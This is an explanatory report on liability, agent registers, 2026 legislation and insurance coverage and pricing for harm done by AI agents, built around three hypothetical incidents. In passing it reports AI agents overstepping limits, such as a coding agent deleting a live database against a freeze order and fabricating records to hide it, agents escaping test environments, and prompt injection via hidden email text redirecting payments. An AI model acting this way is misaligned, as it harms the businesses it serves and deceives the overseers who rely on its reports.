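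Ball starts from the same presumption for AI agents, that the user is responsible for what the agent does, including crimes it commits on the user's behalf, unless it "wildly violates" the scope of its job. The developer's user agreement, the user's prompts and perhaps the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) define that scope. If a user asks an agent to book a flight, using an airline's website is plainly within scope, and kidnapping an airline boss's son to get the ticket is not. For cases in between, such as mistakes about the budget or the airline, Ball's answer is "it depends". He accepts this because civil courts have long-established ways to resolve such cases.

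This combines two inherited categories by treating the agent as a tool by default, with an exception based on an employee's scope of work. The distributor would probably have to pay in incident A, because ordering too much is doing the job badly rather than departing wildly from it.

The problem is that the developer writes two of the three documents. An agreement allowing "any step reasonably useful to the task" would leave very little outside the scope, and the user would pay for nearly everything. Ball concedes that a system prompt the user has never seen may not count, but the user agreement would count.

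Judges have also had few cases to decide so far. The Character.AI suits settled, Derek Mobley's is still pending, and the Air Canada decision binds no other court. Ball wants a special court or arbitration system for AI agents. Private arbitration would worsen this shortage, because it is usually confidential and sets no precedents.

### Registers of AI agents

A commenter on Ball's post thought that AI agents should be identifiable and carry a record of their authority, which others could check before dealing with them. Blycha and colleagues have worked out a much more elaborate version. An independent register would list each agent and tie it to at least one identified person or company. A machine-readable legal document would set out the agent's authority, and software would check each action against the document as the agent worked. Revoking the document would end the authority.

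They argue that today's login systems can show that an AI agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. In Incident A, for example, the AI agent had technical permission to place a $400,000 order but legal authority for only $50,000, and the supplier could see neither figure. With a register, the supplier could have looked up the legal limit.

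A register of AI agents borrows the idea of written authority from agency law, and it could help deployers at the expense of outsiders. If anyone can look up the limit on an agent's authority, a supplier who doesn't check will struggle to say that it reasonably believed the order was authorized. English law once treated everyone who dealt with a company as having read its registered constitution, but Parliament has largely abolished that rule because it was so unfair to outsiders. A register of AI agents would need to avoid the same unfairness, perhaps by expecting outsiders to check only unusual transactions.

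A register is also least effective for the AI agents that most need to be on it. The operator who set an AI agent loose on Shambaugh's project hid his name, and OpenAI's experimental model got into the Medicare portal during a test. Blycha and colleagues say that participants outside their system are one of its limits, and they want organisations to admit only registered AI agents. A bank could do that, but a public website often can't tell an AI agent from a person using a browser.

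### Bills and official frameworks in 2026

The AI AGENT Act would create a register in American law, though only for consumers. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) announced the bill in July, after releasing a draft in June. DLA Piper (2026) says people could designate a "custodial user agent" to act for them online and in their best interests, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would make the rules and keep the register. Large platforms would have to admit authorised AI agents "on the same terms as a user", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Amazon would then find it much harder to block Perplexity's assistant.

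The June draft would also require real-time records of an AI agent's actions, and would stop it from passing its authority to another company or AI system without the user's express permission. Biometric Update contrasts this with treating an AI agent as "just another software tool". Paubox reports that providers would have to link each AI agent to the identity of its human operator. The FTC could remove a provider from the register but couldn't bar platforms from dealing with it.

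The existing category here is the contractor who is also a legal agent, such as a stockbroker, and must put the client's interests first. DLA Piper traces the idea of designating someone to act for you online to a bill Warner introduced in 2019, before anything like today's AI agents existed. The current bill is as much a competition measure as an AI one. It wouldn't cover any of the three incidents, because the distributor isn't a consumer. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

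Singapore has instead issued guidance for companies that deploy AI agents. Its digital ministry announced the framework in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and its media regulator updated it in May (IMDA, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework has four parts, the first of which is assessing and limiting the risks, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The update adds advice on AI agents that work together, agents from outside vendors, and people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

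This mostly treats agents as privileged software, but adds some of an employer's duty to supervise. Like the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, it gives victims no new legal claim but could be used as evidence of carelessness.

The EU has no separate rules for AI agents. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commission confirmed the EU's AI Act covers them, even though the Act doesn't define the term. The Act works like product regulation and sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. Arthur Cox, a law firm, lists employment, essential services and law enforcement among the high-risk areas, where the main duties now start on 2 December 2027. An AI agent that screens job applicants would usually be high-risk, but one that buys printer paper isn't, however much money it can spend.

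The Commission also differs from Interface on human supervision. According to the newsletter p4sc4l, keeping a person involved doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class under the Commission's draft guidelines. On Interface's scale, it would lower the AI agent's level and keep more of the liability with the user.

Since 2 August 2026, an EU duty relevant to incident A has required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know when they are dealing with AI, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). A European supplier's order clerk would therefore know that software had sent the $400,000 order, and she would find it harder to say that she had no reason to check. The duty doesn't cover an AI agent that only talks to another machine, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out, so nobody would be notified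 if the supplier's order desk were also an AI agent.

The review that followed Australia's Medicare breach recommended options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia has had one for foreign bribery since 2024. A company commits it when an associate, such as an employee or contractor, bribes a foreign official for the company's gain, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. A version for AI agents would put the software in the employee's place. But the bribery offence depends on someone committing bribery, which requires intent, and a model can't be guilty of a crime. Parliament would have to define the underlying wrong by what the AI system did, such as entering a restricted government database without permission.

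### Drawing the line around an AI agent

If a legislature made developers strictly liable only for "AI agents", a developer could redesign its product to fall outside the definition, much as companies have long rewritten contracts to turn employees into contractors. Rewriting software is easier. The distributor's vendor, for example, could have an ordinary script check the stock, ask a model which supplier to use and how much to buy, and then place the order. Because the model would make one choice and call no tools, the product would fall short of the AI Agent Index's minimum of three tool calls, but it could still buy $400,000 of goods that nobody wanted.

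A test based on capability doesn't work much better. Ball asks whether a Wall Street trading program that can make millions of dollars in a day is more or less capable than GPT-4, which can write poems about thermodynamics. Interface's levels have the same problem, and changing a setting can move an AI agent from one level to another overnight. A special liability category would therefore replace the argument about whether an AI agent is an employee or a product with one about whether a program is an AI agent, a question on which judges have no body of precedent.

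Lawmakers can avoid arguing over what counts as an AI agent by basing a rule on something else. AB 316 applies to all AI, and the EU's high-risk rules depend on how a system is used. A duty to get confirmation could apply to an act, such as paying a large sum to a new account or sending thousands of customer records outside the company, whether a script, an AI agent or a clerk is about to do it.

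The AI AGENT Act has to specify which software it covers, because it would give that software a right to enter other companies' platforms, and platforms such as Amazon need to know which software has that right. Warner's register is a practical solution, since a platform can check whether an AI agent is listed. But the register won't work for liability in general. A rule that covered only registered AI agents would have left Shambaugh with no claim, and would give careless operators a reason not to register.

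## What existing insurance policies cover and exclude

In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a faulty output that costs a third party money, and an outage at a major AI provider. They wrote that each would involve different policies but, as *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out, they did not name the policies.

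When a loss involves an AI agent, the insurer decides whether it meets the test in a particular policy, and each kind of policy has a different test. A general liability insurer looks at the type of harm, a cyber insurer at whether there was a security event, a crime insurer at who took the money and how, and an errors-and-omissions insurer at the service the company sold. Insurers seldom have to classify the agent itself, but its category matters when a policy's definitions depend on it, as the definition of "employee" does.

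### General liability and the type of harm

If the distributor's AI agent steered a warehouse robot into a visitor, the general liability insurer would ordinarily pay her bodily injury claim, just as if a forklift driver had hit her. Incidents A and B involve no bodily injury. In A, a supplier wants to be paid for goods. In B, the distributor has lost its own money, and general liability covers only what a company owes to others.

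Deleted data doesn't count as property damage either, because standard policies limit that term to tangible things. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, describes a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database after its user had told it to freeze all changes. The agent then made up about 4,000 records, which hid the loss. A client who lost a database this way would have to seek coverage under another policy.

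Incident C comes closer to being covered, because "personal and advertising injury" covers specific wrongs, including publishing material that violates somebody's privacy. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the insurer Travelers had to defend Portal Healthcare, which had left patients' records where a search engine could find them. Two years earlier a New York judge had ruled against Sony after hackers stole its customers' data, because the hackers, not Sony, had done the publishing. The distributor's own software sent the 20,000 records, so its position is more like Portal's, although the records went to only one company. But since 2014 insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for claims over the disclosure of personal information, and the distributor's policy probably has it.

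### Cyber insurance and the security event

Cyber policies pay for a company's own costs after an incident, such as investigation, repairs and lost income, and for claims others make against it. Most are designed around a specific security event, such as an employee stealing data or an attack that takes down a server, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Reuters report in Claims Journal, 2026). An AI agent can cause a loss without any such event by using access the company deliberately gave it.

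Policies usually describe the insured event as unauthorised access to, or use of, the company's computers. In incident C the distributor had authorised the AI agent to open the customer file, but nobody had authorised it to email the file to a supplier. The distributor would argue that this was unauthorised use, while the insurer would stress that the access was authorised. Some policies expressly include people who misuse a valid login, which would help the distributor unless the wording requires a human culprit.

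Many cyber policies are also triggered by the loss or unauthorised disclosure of personal information, even without a break-in, because companies wanted cover for mistakes such as a clerk emailing a spreadsheet to the wrong address. Incident C is the same kind of accident, caused by software instead of a clerk, so a policy with this trigger would probably cover it. For a company whose AI agent can read customer data, this is the first clause to check.

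Incident B raises a different question, which is whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access under a cyber policy. The fraudster never logged in. He sent an email, which anybody may do, but hidden text in it controlled the distributor's payment software. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the question as unsettled. The better view is that the fraudster used a system without permission. Somebody who shouts through an open window and gets a voice assistant to unlock the front door has used a device that isn't his, even before he steps inside.

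Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, using insurers' public materials rather than signed contracts. One of the threats is Willison's "lethal trifecta", in which an AI agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. The distributor's agent has all three. Leung and colleagues found no product that clearly covered or clearly excluded this combination. They think removing one of the three should come before insurance.

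Cyber policies also distinguish between a company's own computers and those of outside providers. They often cover some losses from an outage at a technology provider, typically one with which the company has a written contract. The distributor has a contract with the vendor of its AI agent, but probably not with the developer from which the vendor rents the model. If the model stops working and no supplies arrive for a week, the insurer could argue that the loss isn't covered because the distributor has no contract with the developer.

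### Crime insurance and who took the money

Crime policies cover theft by employees, and they commonly define an employee as a natural person whom the company pays and has the right to direct and control. The right to direct and control resembles the test in employment law, but "natural person" rules out software. A court could therefore hold the distributor liable for its AI agent as if the agent were an employee, while the distributor's crime insurer correctly refused to treat it as one. The agent's conduct also wouldn't fit the idea of theft, since the agent keeps nothing.

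Crime policies may also cover computer fraud by outsiders, but courts have disagreed about whether this includes emails that trick people into paying. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against Apache, an oil company that had sent about $7 million to criminals posing as a supplier. The court thought the criminals' email was incidental, because Apache's employees had looked into the request and then decided to pay. In 2018 another appeals court ruled for Medidata, a software company that had wired $4.8 million after receiving emails doctored to look as if its president had sent them, because it thought the fraudsters had tampered with the email system itself.

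These cases suggest that the distributor has a better claim for incident B than a company whose clerk fell for the same email. No employee acted between the message and the payment, so it is harder to call the computer's role incidental. In another 2018 case, the seafood importer Aqua Star lost because its policy excluded losses from data entered by a natural person with authority to use the system, and an employee had typed in the fraudster's bank details. An AI agent isn't a natural person, so that exclusion might not apply to incident B.

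The insurer could still cite a 2015 ruling by New York's highest court that similar cover applied to losses caused by people who broke into a computer system, but not to losses caused by false information from people allowed to use it. The insurer could argue that the fraudster submitted false information through an ordinary inbox and that the AI agent had permission to pay.

Insurers responded to disputes like these by selling separate social engineering cover, for cases in which a criminal persuades somebody to send money. This cover usually has a much lower limit than the rest of the policy. If it requires the criminal to have deceived an employee, it won't cover losses caused by deceiving an AI agent. Claims may be disputed even when the victim is human. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024, when criminals used deepfake video calls to impersonate its executives. Rosanes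 (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, expects a claim like this to start a dispute over whether the transfer was voluntary or fraudulent.

### Errors-and-omissions insurance and the service sold

Errors-and-omissions insurance pays when a company makes a mistake in the services listed in its policy and a client loses money. The distributor sells goods and does its purchasing for itself, so a bad purchase by its AI agent isn't a mistake in a service to a client. A firm that runs other companies' purchasing for a fee could have a claim if the same agent made the same mistake.

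The vendor that sold the AI agent is in the technology business, so its errors-and-omissions insurer might pay if the distributor sued it for leaving out a hard spending cap. But these policies commonly exclude liability that a company has only because of a promise in a contract. If the vendor had promised to keep every order under $50,000, its insurer would therefore be less likely to pay, even though the promise would make the distributor's lawsuit easier to win.

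Fenwick calls the general problem "classification risk", because cover usually depends on how the injured party frames the claim, not on the technology. If an AI tool rejects a job applicant and she alleges discrimination, the employer would look to its employment practices policy. If the employer sues the tool's vendor over the same rejection, alleging defective software, that claim falls under the vendor's errors-and-omissions policy.

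### The three incidents under four policies

The table covers policies that the distributor itself might hold, before any AI exclusion.

| Policy | A: unwanted $400,000 order | B: $400,000 paid to a fraudster | C: 20,000 records sent to a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | No, even before the AI exclusions. The price of goods isn't injury or damage. | No, even before the AI exclusions. The distributor lost its own money. | Probably not, even before the AI exclusions, if the policy has the 2014 form on personal information. |
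| Cyber | No. There was no security event. | Perhaps, if it includes cover for fraudulent transfers, often with a low limit. | Probably, if it covers accidental disclosure. Doubtful if it requires unauthorised access. |
| Crime | No. Nobody stole anything. | Perhaps, as computer fraud. Not as employee theft. | No. Crime cover is for the company's own money and goods. |
| Errors and omissions | No. The distributor buys for itself. | No, for the same reason. | No, unless it includes privacy cover. |

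No policy in the table covers Incident A. Insurers generally don't cover bad purchases, so this has little to do with AI. If they covered them, a company could order whatever it liked and claim for anything it couldn't sell.

When an insurer does pay, the amount can depend on how many events the loss counts as. Suppose the fraudster's hidden text caused eight payments of $50,000, and the distributor must bear the first $25,000 of each event. The insurer would pay $375,000 if the payments counted as one event, but only $200,000 if they counted as eight. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that billions of dollars depended on whether the attack on the Twin Towers was one event or two. The usual tests of time and place work badly for software, so the report suggests that policies specify what links AI losses together, such as a single faulty dataset. In incident B, the obvious link is the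 email.

### Silent AI and silent cyber

None of the clauses discussed so far mentions AI. Cover for an AI loss that exists only because the policy doesn't mention AI is called silent AI. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. AIUC sells insurance for AI agents, so it stands to gain when companies worry about their existing policies, but the figure is plausible because few policies from before 2025 mention AI.

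The name comes from "silent cyber". In 2017 malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies written for fires and storms. Its insurers argued that the malware was a Russian act of war, but a New Jersey appeals court rejected that defence in 2023. After NotPetya, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, required insurers to state whether their property cover included cyber losses. The deadline was 2020, according to Leung and colleagues.

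AI losses may be harder to classify than cyber losses. Leung and colleagues explain that the question in a silent cyber case is usually whether a cyber event is part of some other loss, as it was for Merck. In an AI case, the insurer may have to work out whether the AI caused the loss, was a tool someone used, was the product that failed, or was merely present. In incident B, the AI was arguably the cause, the tool and the failed product at once.

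Silent cover also scatters AI losses across cyber, general liability and other policies, where they are hard to count. As a result, an insurer can't tell how much AI risk it has taken on, and its staff don't learn from the claims. Customers can't be sure what is covered either. In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals had a client with an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year, and insurance fully covered just over half of those losses.

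### The ISO forms of January 2026

Most American general liability insurers base their policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. An insurer changes a standard policy by attaching an endorsement, a short form that adds or removes terms. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional endorsements on generative AI, which PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprints in full.

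| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, for harm from goods already sold or work already finished | Bodily injury and property damage |

Verisk's general liability exclusions for generative AI each apply to harm "arising out of" the technology. The forms define generative AI as a system that has learned from data and can "create content or responses", and give examples including written text, video and computer code. Verisk drew the definition from government sources and the association of state insurance regulators, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

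Many American courts read "arising out of" broadly, so that a loss arises out of something if it wouldn't have happened without it. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. Suppose the distributor's AI agent schedules a delivery for dusk instead of noon, and the driver backs into a cyclist. Without the agent, the lorry wouldn't have been there. Losing accident cover for that reason would be absurd, and a court would probably look for a closer connection, because courts also read exclusions narrowly. But an insurer could still use the wording to dispute the claim.

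The forms also don't specify whose AI must be involved. If a supplier used AI to design a ladder that a distributor resold, an injured customer's claim against the distributor might arise out of generative AI even though the distributor never used any. Presenters at an industry session predicted a "broad sweep" when claims come in, partly because the definitions don't separate a company's own tools from outside services (Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*).

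PropertyCasualty360 says the exclusion forms clarify that general liability insurance was never meant to cover generative AI, but also that adding one will generally reduce cover because older policies had no such exclusion. These two statements are in tension. Lathrop GPM takes a view that favors customers, arguing that the rush to add exclusions suggests policies without them may cover AI losses.

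### An AI agent that acts

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* interprets the ISO definition as covering both systems that return content and wait and systems that plan and act over a long period, although an AI agent that buys supplies doesn't obviously "create content". It accepts the wording for an exclusion but argues that policies which expressly cover AI should distinguish between the two kinds of system.

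This reading is probably right. The definition depends on what the system can do, not on what it did in a particular incident, and the language model inside an AI agent can write. An AI agent also acts by writing, since the model's request to pay a supplier is a written response.

A policyholder could reply that an ordinary reader would expect this exclusion to apply to a chatbot's false statement or a copied picture, not to a visitor's broken leg. Independent Agent distinguishes generative AI from regular AI, which processes data and makes decisions, and a robot's wrong turn looks like a decision. That argument helps the policyholder if the robot's program only classifies camera images, but does little if a language model chose the turn. Whether the same accident is insured could depend on the robot's software, which the distributor may never have asked about.

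The ISO forms make little difference to the distributor's three incidents, because they only affect general liability cover, which wouldn't have paid for A or B and probably wouldn't have paid for C. They matter far more to a company whose AI agent publishes things. If a company had run the AI agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post, general liability would normally have covered a defamation claim by him as personal and advertising injury, but CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would have removed that cover.

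### Berkley's absolute exclusion

The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for directors-and-officers policies (which cover claims against a company's leaders), errors-and-omissions policies and fiduciary policies. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* quotes its definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". This clearly includes AI agents that act. It also includes spam filters, as California's AB 316 does, but AB 316 is a liability law, so its breadth helps victims, whereas a broad exclusion reduces what the insurance covers.

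Suppose an accountant's spam filter hides a client's email and the client misses a tax deadline. The accountant bought errors-and-omissions cover for this sort of mistake, but the insurer may not pay if the policy excludes losses "attributable to" AI.

The exclusion applies to other people's use of AI as well as the company's own. Independent Agent quotes the wording as "by any person or entity", and according to the trade magazine Insurance Journal, the exclusion extends to a policyholder's failure to identify AI content from somebody else. A firm of advisers that believed a deepfake of its client could lose cover without having used AI at all. The exclusion also applies to a company's AI policies and procedures. If shareholders sued the distributor's directors for ignoring the official advice to keep AI agents away from sensitive tasks, a directors-and-officers insurer with this wording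 could refuse to pay.

Leung and colleagues coded Berkley's form as excluding 39 of their 55 threats and the ISO forms as excluding only three. The gap is partly due to their cautious reading of the ISO wording, which they warn may exclude more in practice. But Berkley's form is still broader, because it applies to errors-and-omissions insurance, where a client's claim over an AI agent's bad work would normally go, and the ISO forms don't.

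### How many insurers use the exclusions?

Nobody has published a count of the insurers adopting the ISO forms, and Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know the number. State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI from general liability policies, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information. AIG and Great American have also asked to exclude AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

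Once a form is approved, an insurer may attach it to every policy, to a few risky customers' policies or to none. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the specialist AI insurer Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately, but his company sells cover for the excluded risks. Alana McMullin of Lathrop GPM also expects rapid adoption of some kind of AI exclusion, but she told Insurance Journal that some insurers may hold back because so many businesses now use AI that a policy excluding it is harder to sell. Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co, quoted in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how widely insurers adopt the exclusions.

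### How cyber insurers responded in 2026

Most cyber insurers, by contrast, were clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to a Reuters report that drew on eight executives at major companies and on analysts. The report followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies. Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh said underwriters see the importance of continuing to offer a product that covers such events.

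QBE's head of cyber, Serene Davis, called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". If an AI-related event leads to an ordinary cyber incident, QBE's cyber policy still covers the losses. This works well when somebody else's AI agent attacks the insured company. Hugging Face clearly had a security event when an OpenAI model got into its systems, whatever the model was trying to do, although a few definitions that assume a human attacker might need changing. The approach works less well when the company's own agent causes the trouble. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. In an example from Claims Journal, a company lets an AI agent into its network to fix security flaws, and the agent exploits one of them and exposes sensitive data.

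Some executives told Reuters that parts of the industry are discussing two targeted exclusions, one of them for losses that a single model or platform causes at many companies at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a similar clause, which would exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, but says it would be hard to apply. In incident A, the insurer would have to show whether the AI agent ignored the $50,000 limit because of a flaw in the model or because the distributor had worded the instruction badly. Without detailed logs, the clause would only postpone the dispute from when the policy is drafted to when a claim is handled.

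The other exclusion would apply when an AI agent, acting as designed, makes a costly decision on its own. Some insurers may decide that this isn't a cyber event. That seems fair for incident A, which no cyber policy was meant to cover. It would be much less fair for incident C, because an insurer that pays when a clerk emails the wrong file has no obvious reason to refuse when software does it. But "acting as designed" could describe either incident. In incident C, the AI agent had no identifiable malfunction and used access that the distributor had designed it to have.

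### Insurers' reasons and policyholders' objections

Insurers worry most about many losses happening at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could let through thousands of defective items before anyone noticed, where a human inspector might have missed one. Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on. Lam argues that without exclusions, some underwriters would refuse to insure certain companies at all. A policy that excludes AI can then leave the customer better off than no policy.

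Lawsuits are rising too. Insurance Journal cites a Gallagher study that found a 978% increase in AI-related suits between 2021 and 2025. The total is still small, at a little over 700 cases nationwide between 2020 and 2025, according to Gallagher Re. Many concern patents or copyright, so they are of little use to an insurer assessing a distributor's purchasing software. The size of individual claims is better evidence. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in Google's AI search summaries.

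None of this justifies excluding a loss merely because AI had some part in it. Lyons's production line is a good reason to limit what an insurer pays for one faulty system, and a shared model is a good reason to limit losses across many customers. Neither reason applies to the accountant's spam filter. Lathrop GPM warns that insurers may deny claims in which AI played only a small part. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI, which could apply to a firm that had used a chatbot to tidy one paragraph of a long report.

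Fenwick's main concern is the combined effect of separate exclusions. Each insurer narrows its own policy, and a company may find after a loss that its cyber, errors-and-omissions and directors-and-officers policies now all exclude it. Sometimes the insurer makes the change by revising a definition, so searching for "AI exclusion" won't find it. Companies can buy specialist AI insurance to fill some of the gaps, though that means paying again for cover they may have thought they had.

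Policyholders have some legal protection because, as Jones Day notes, exclusions must be clear and courts interpret them narrowly, giving words their ordinary meaning. No leading case yet shows how courts will apply these rules to AI exclusions. McMullin expects the first disputes to be over errors-and-omissions and directors-and-officers policies.

Companies can also negotiate exceptions before they sign. Jones Day suggests asking for exceptions for incidental use of AI, security failures and vicarious liability. The vicarious liability exception would help if a court treated an AI agent like an employee, because the insurer would have agreed to cover the employer's liability. Dubose and Van Houten say the result can depend on how important the customer is to the insurer. A distributor with $60 million in revenue may not be important enough to get these exceptions.

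## How an underwriter could price an agent under each category

An underwriter decides whether an insurer should take on a risk and what to charge for it. She starts with the expected loss, which is how often losses happen (the frequency) multiplied by their average cost (the severity). If one delivery van in ten crashes each year and the average crash costs $5,000, the expected loss is $500 per van per year. The premium has to be higher because the insurer must pay staff and brokers, wants a profit, and may have underestimated the frequency.

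Insurers calculate a premium by multiplying a rate by an exposure base, a quantity that should rise and fall with the risk. If the base is the number of vans, a company with ten should pay about ten times as much as a company with one. For an AI agent, each category suggests a different base.

### Payroll, fees, sales, access and systems

| Category | Exposure base | The distributor's figure | What it misses |
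|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Payroll | Zero, since the AI agent earns no wage | Almost all of the risk |
| Independent contractor | Contract value | The vendor's fee, say $60,000 a year | How much money the AI agent can move |
| Product | The vendor's sales | The same fee, as part of the vendor's revenue | How each customer uses the product |
| Privileged software | Access rights and security controls | Payment credentials and the customer file | How often the AI agent acts, and how sensibly |
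| Remote-access tool | Systems reached | One bank, one inbox and 40 supplier websites | What the AI agent can do in each system |

Pricing by payroll gives the strangest result. Insurers price workers' compensation and some general liability policies this way because more hours of work usually mean more accidents. Suppose the distributor's AI agent replaces four clerks who earned $50,000 each. At $1 per $100 of payroll, the premium falls by $2,000, although the distributor places as many orders as before and nobody yet knows whether the software makes fewer mistakes. The insurer could charge for the wages the AI agent replaced, but that amount could change during the policy, since the same software might do the work of four clerks in March and forty in December.

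A vendor's fee is easy to look up, but it may be the same whether the customer lets the AI agent spend $500 or $500,000. The vendor's sales are a sensible base for pricing its own policy, since a vendor with 500 customers can cause more harm than one with five. Sales don't work as a base for free software such as OpenClaw.

Access and controls are a better basis for pricing. Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. But access is a better guide to the size of possible losses than to their number. An AI agent with payment rights would get the same score whether it ran once a month or all day. Counting the systems an agent can access would also give a bank account the same weight as a stationery catalogue.

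### Pricing by actions and authority limits

A better exposure base would combine the number of consequential actions, such as payments, orders and messages to outsiders, with the largest loss each action can cause. The deployer's authority limits set that maximum if software enforces them.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes a similar case for metering. It treats revenue and company size as crude measures and prefers measuring AI use directly, such as by the number of requests to the model or the amount of text it processes. The model's provider could supply these figures, much as devices in commercial vans report how people drive them. For the distributor, though, payments and orders are better measures than the amount of text, because summarising a long report can take far more text than paying $400,000 to a fraudster.

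Suppose an AI agent takes 200,000 actions a year, and one in 50,000 causes a loss averaging $20,000. The underwriter should expect four losses a year, or $80,000, which is 40 cents per action. If she adds $20,000 for uncertainty, and expenses and profit take 20% of the premium, she has to charge $125,000 ($100,000 divided by 0.8).

The margin for uncertainty partly covers bad luck. Even if the estimate is exactly right and the losses are independent, about one year in twenty will bring eight or more losses, totaling at least $160,000.

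Authority limits can reduce the size of losses. Suppose the four losses in a typical year are $5,000, $10,000, $15,000 and $50,000. A hard cap of $25,000 per payment would reduce the total from $80,000 to $55,000 or less, as long as the AI agent couldn't split a larger payment in two. The insurer could offer a lower rate for the cap, and the distributor could decide whether the saving was worth the inconvenience.

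Counting actions also keeps the premium up to date. AIUC, the AI agent insurer that led *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimates that from 2023 to 2025 AI incidents grew about 100% a year while usage grew about 350%. If the distributor's AI agent followed that trend, next year it would take 900,000 actions and cause eight losses instead of four, doubling the expected loss to $160,000 even if revenue and payroll didn't change. AIUC warns that its data are noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

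The hardest number to estimate is the loss rate of one in 50,000 actions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends performance evaluations and red teaming. Performance evaluations run the AI agent on realistic tasks and count its failures, which helps an underwriter estimate how often losses will occur. In red teaming, testers try to make the agent fail as badly as possible, which helps her estimate how severe losses could be. But if she runs 10,000 trial actions without a loss, she can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 3,300. At that rate the distributor would have 60 losses a year, costing $1.2 million. To be equally confident that the rate is no worse than one in 50,000, she would need about 150,000 trials without a loss, and the trials would have to resemble the distributor's real work.

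*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing each task separately, based on the customer, the kind of work and the trace, which is the log of steps the AI agent took. The method scores each step on several features, including how much damage it could do and how uncertain the outcome is, then multiplies the score by how irreversible the step is. A fully reversible step, such as reading a catalogue, therefore adds nothing to the price. The premium is the expected loss, marked up by a percentage, plus a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes.

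In a simulated portfolio, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. Under a flat price for the product, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, in effect subsidising financial firms. The researchers generated the losses from their own rules, so the result mainly shows how unfair a flat price is when customers differ in risk. On 5,000 real coding logs, the score was only somewhat better than chance at ranking dangerous runs above safe ones (0.637, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

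Xu and colleagues also conclude that a general-purpose AI agent isn't insurable by itself, because its past tasks are too varied to predict the next one. An insurer needs a defined role with limited permissions that an underwriter could price, such as ordering supplies from approved vendors, up to $50,000.

### When a thousand firms fail together

These calculations cover one customer at a time. An insurer also has to worry about accumulation, where a single cause creates losses for many customers at once.

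Suppose 1,000 firms buy cover, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of its AI agent. The insurer should expect to pay 1,000 × 1% × $1 million, or $10 million a year on average, whether the firms fail independently or all at once.

The standard deviation, roughly how far a typical year's total falls from the average, is very different:

- **Independent failures:** $1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $3.1 million.
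- **Simultaneous failures:** $1 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $99.5 million.

If the failures are independent, the insurer pays more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If they are simultaneous, it pays $1 billion in one year out of 100 and nothing in the rest. Thirty years of $10 million premiums would cover less than a third of that loss, so the insurer would need a lot of capital to avoid bankruptcy.

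Insurers usually reduce risk by insuring more customers, but that only works for independent failures. With 10,000 firms instead of 1,000, the standard deviation of independent losses falls from 31% of the expected loss to 10%. For simultaneous losses, the standard deviation stays at about ten times the expected loss, however many firms are insured.

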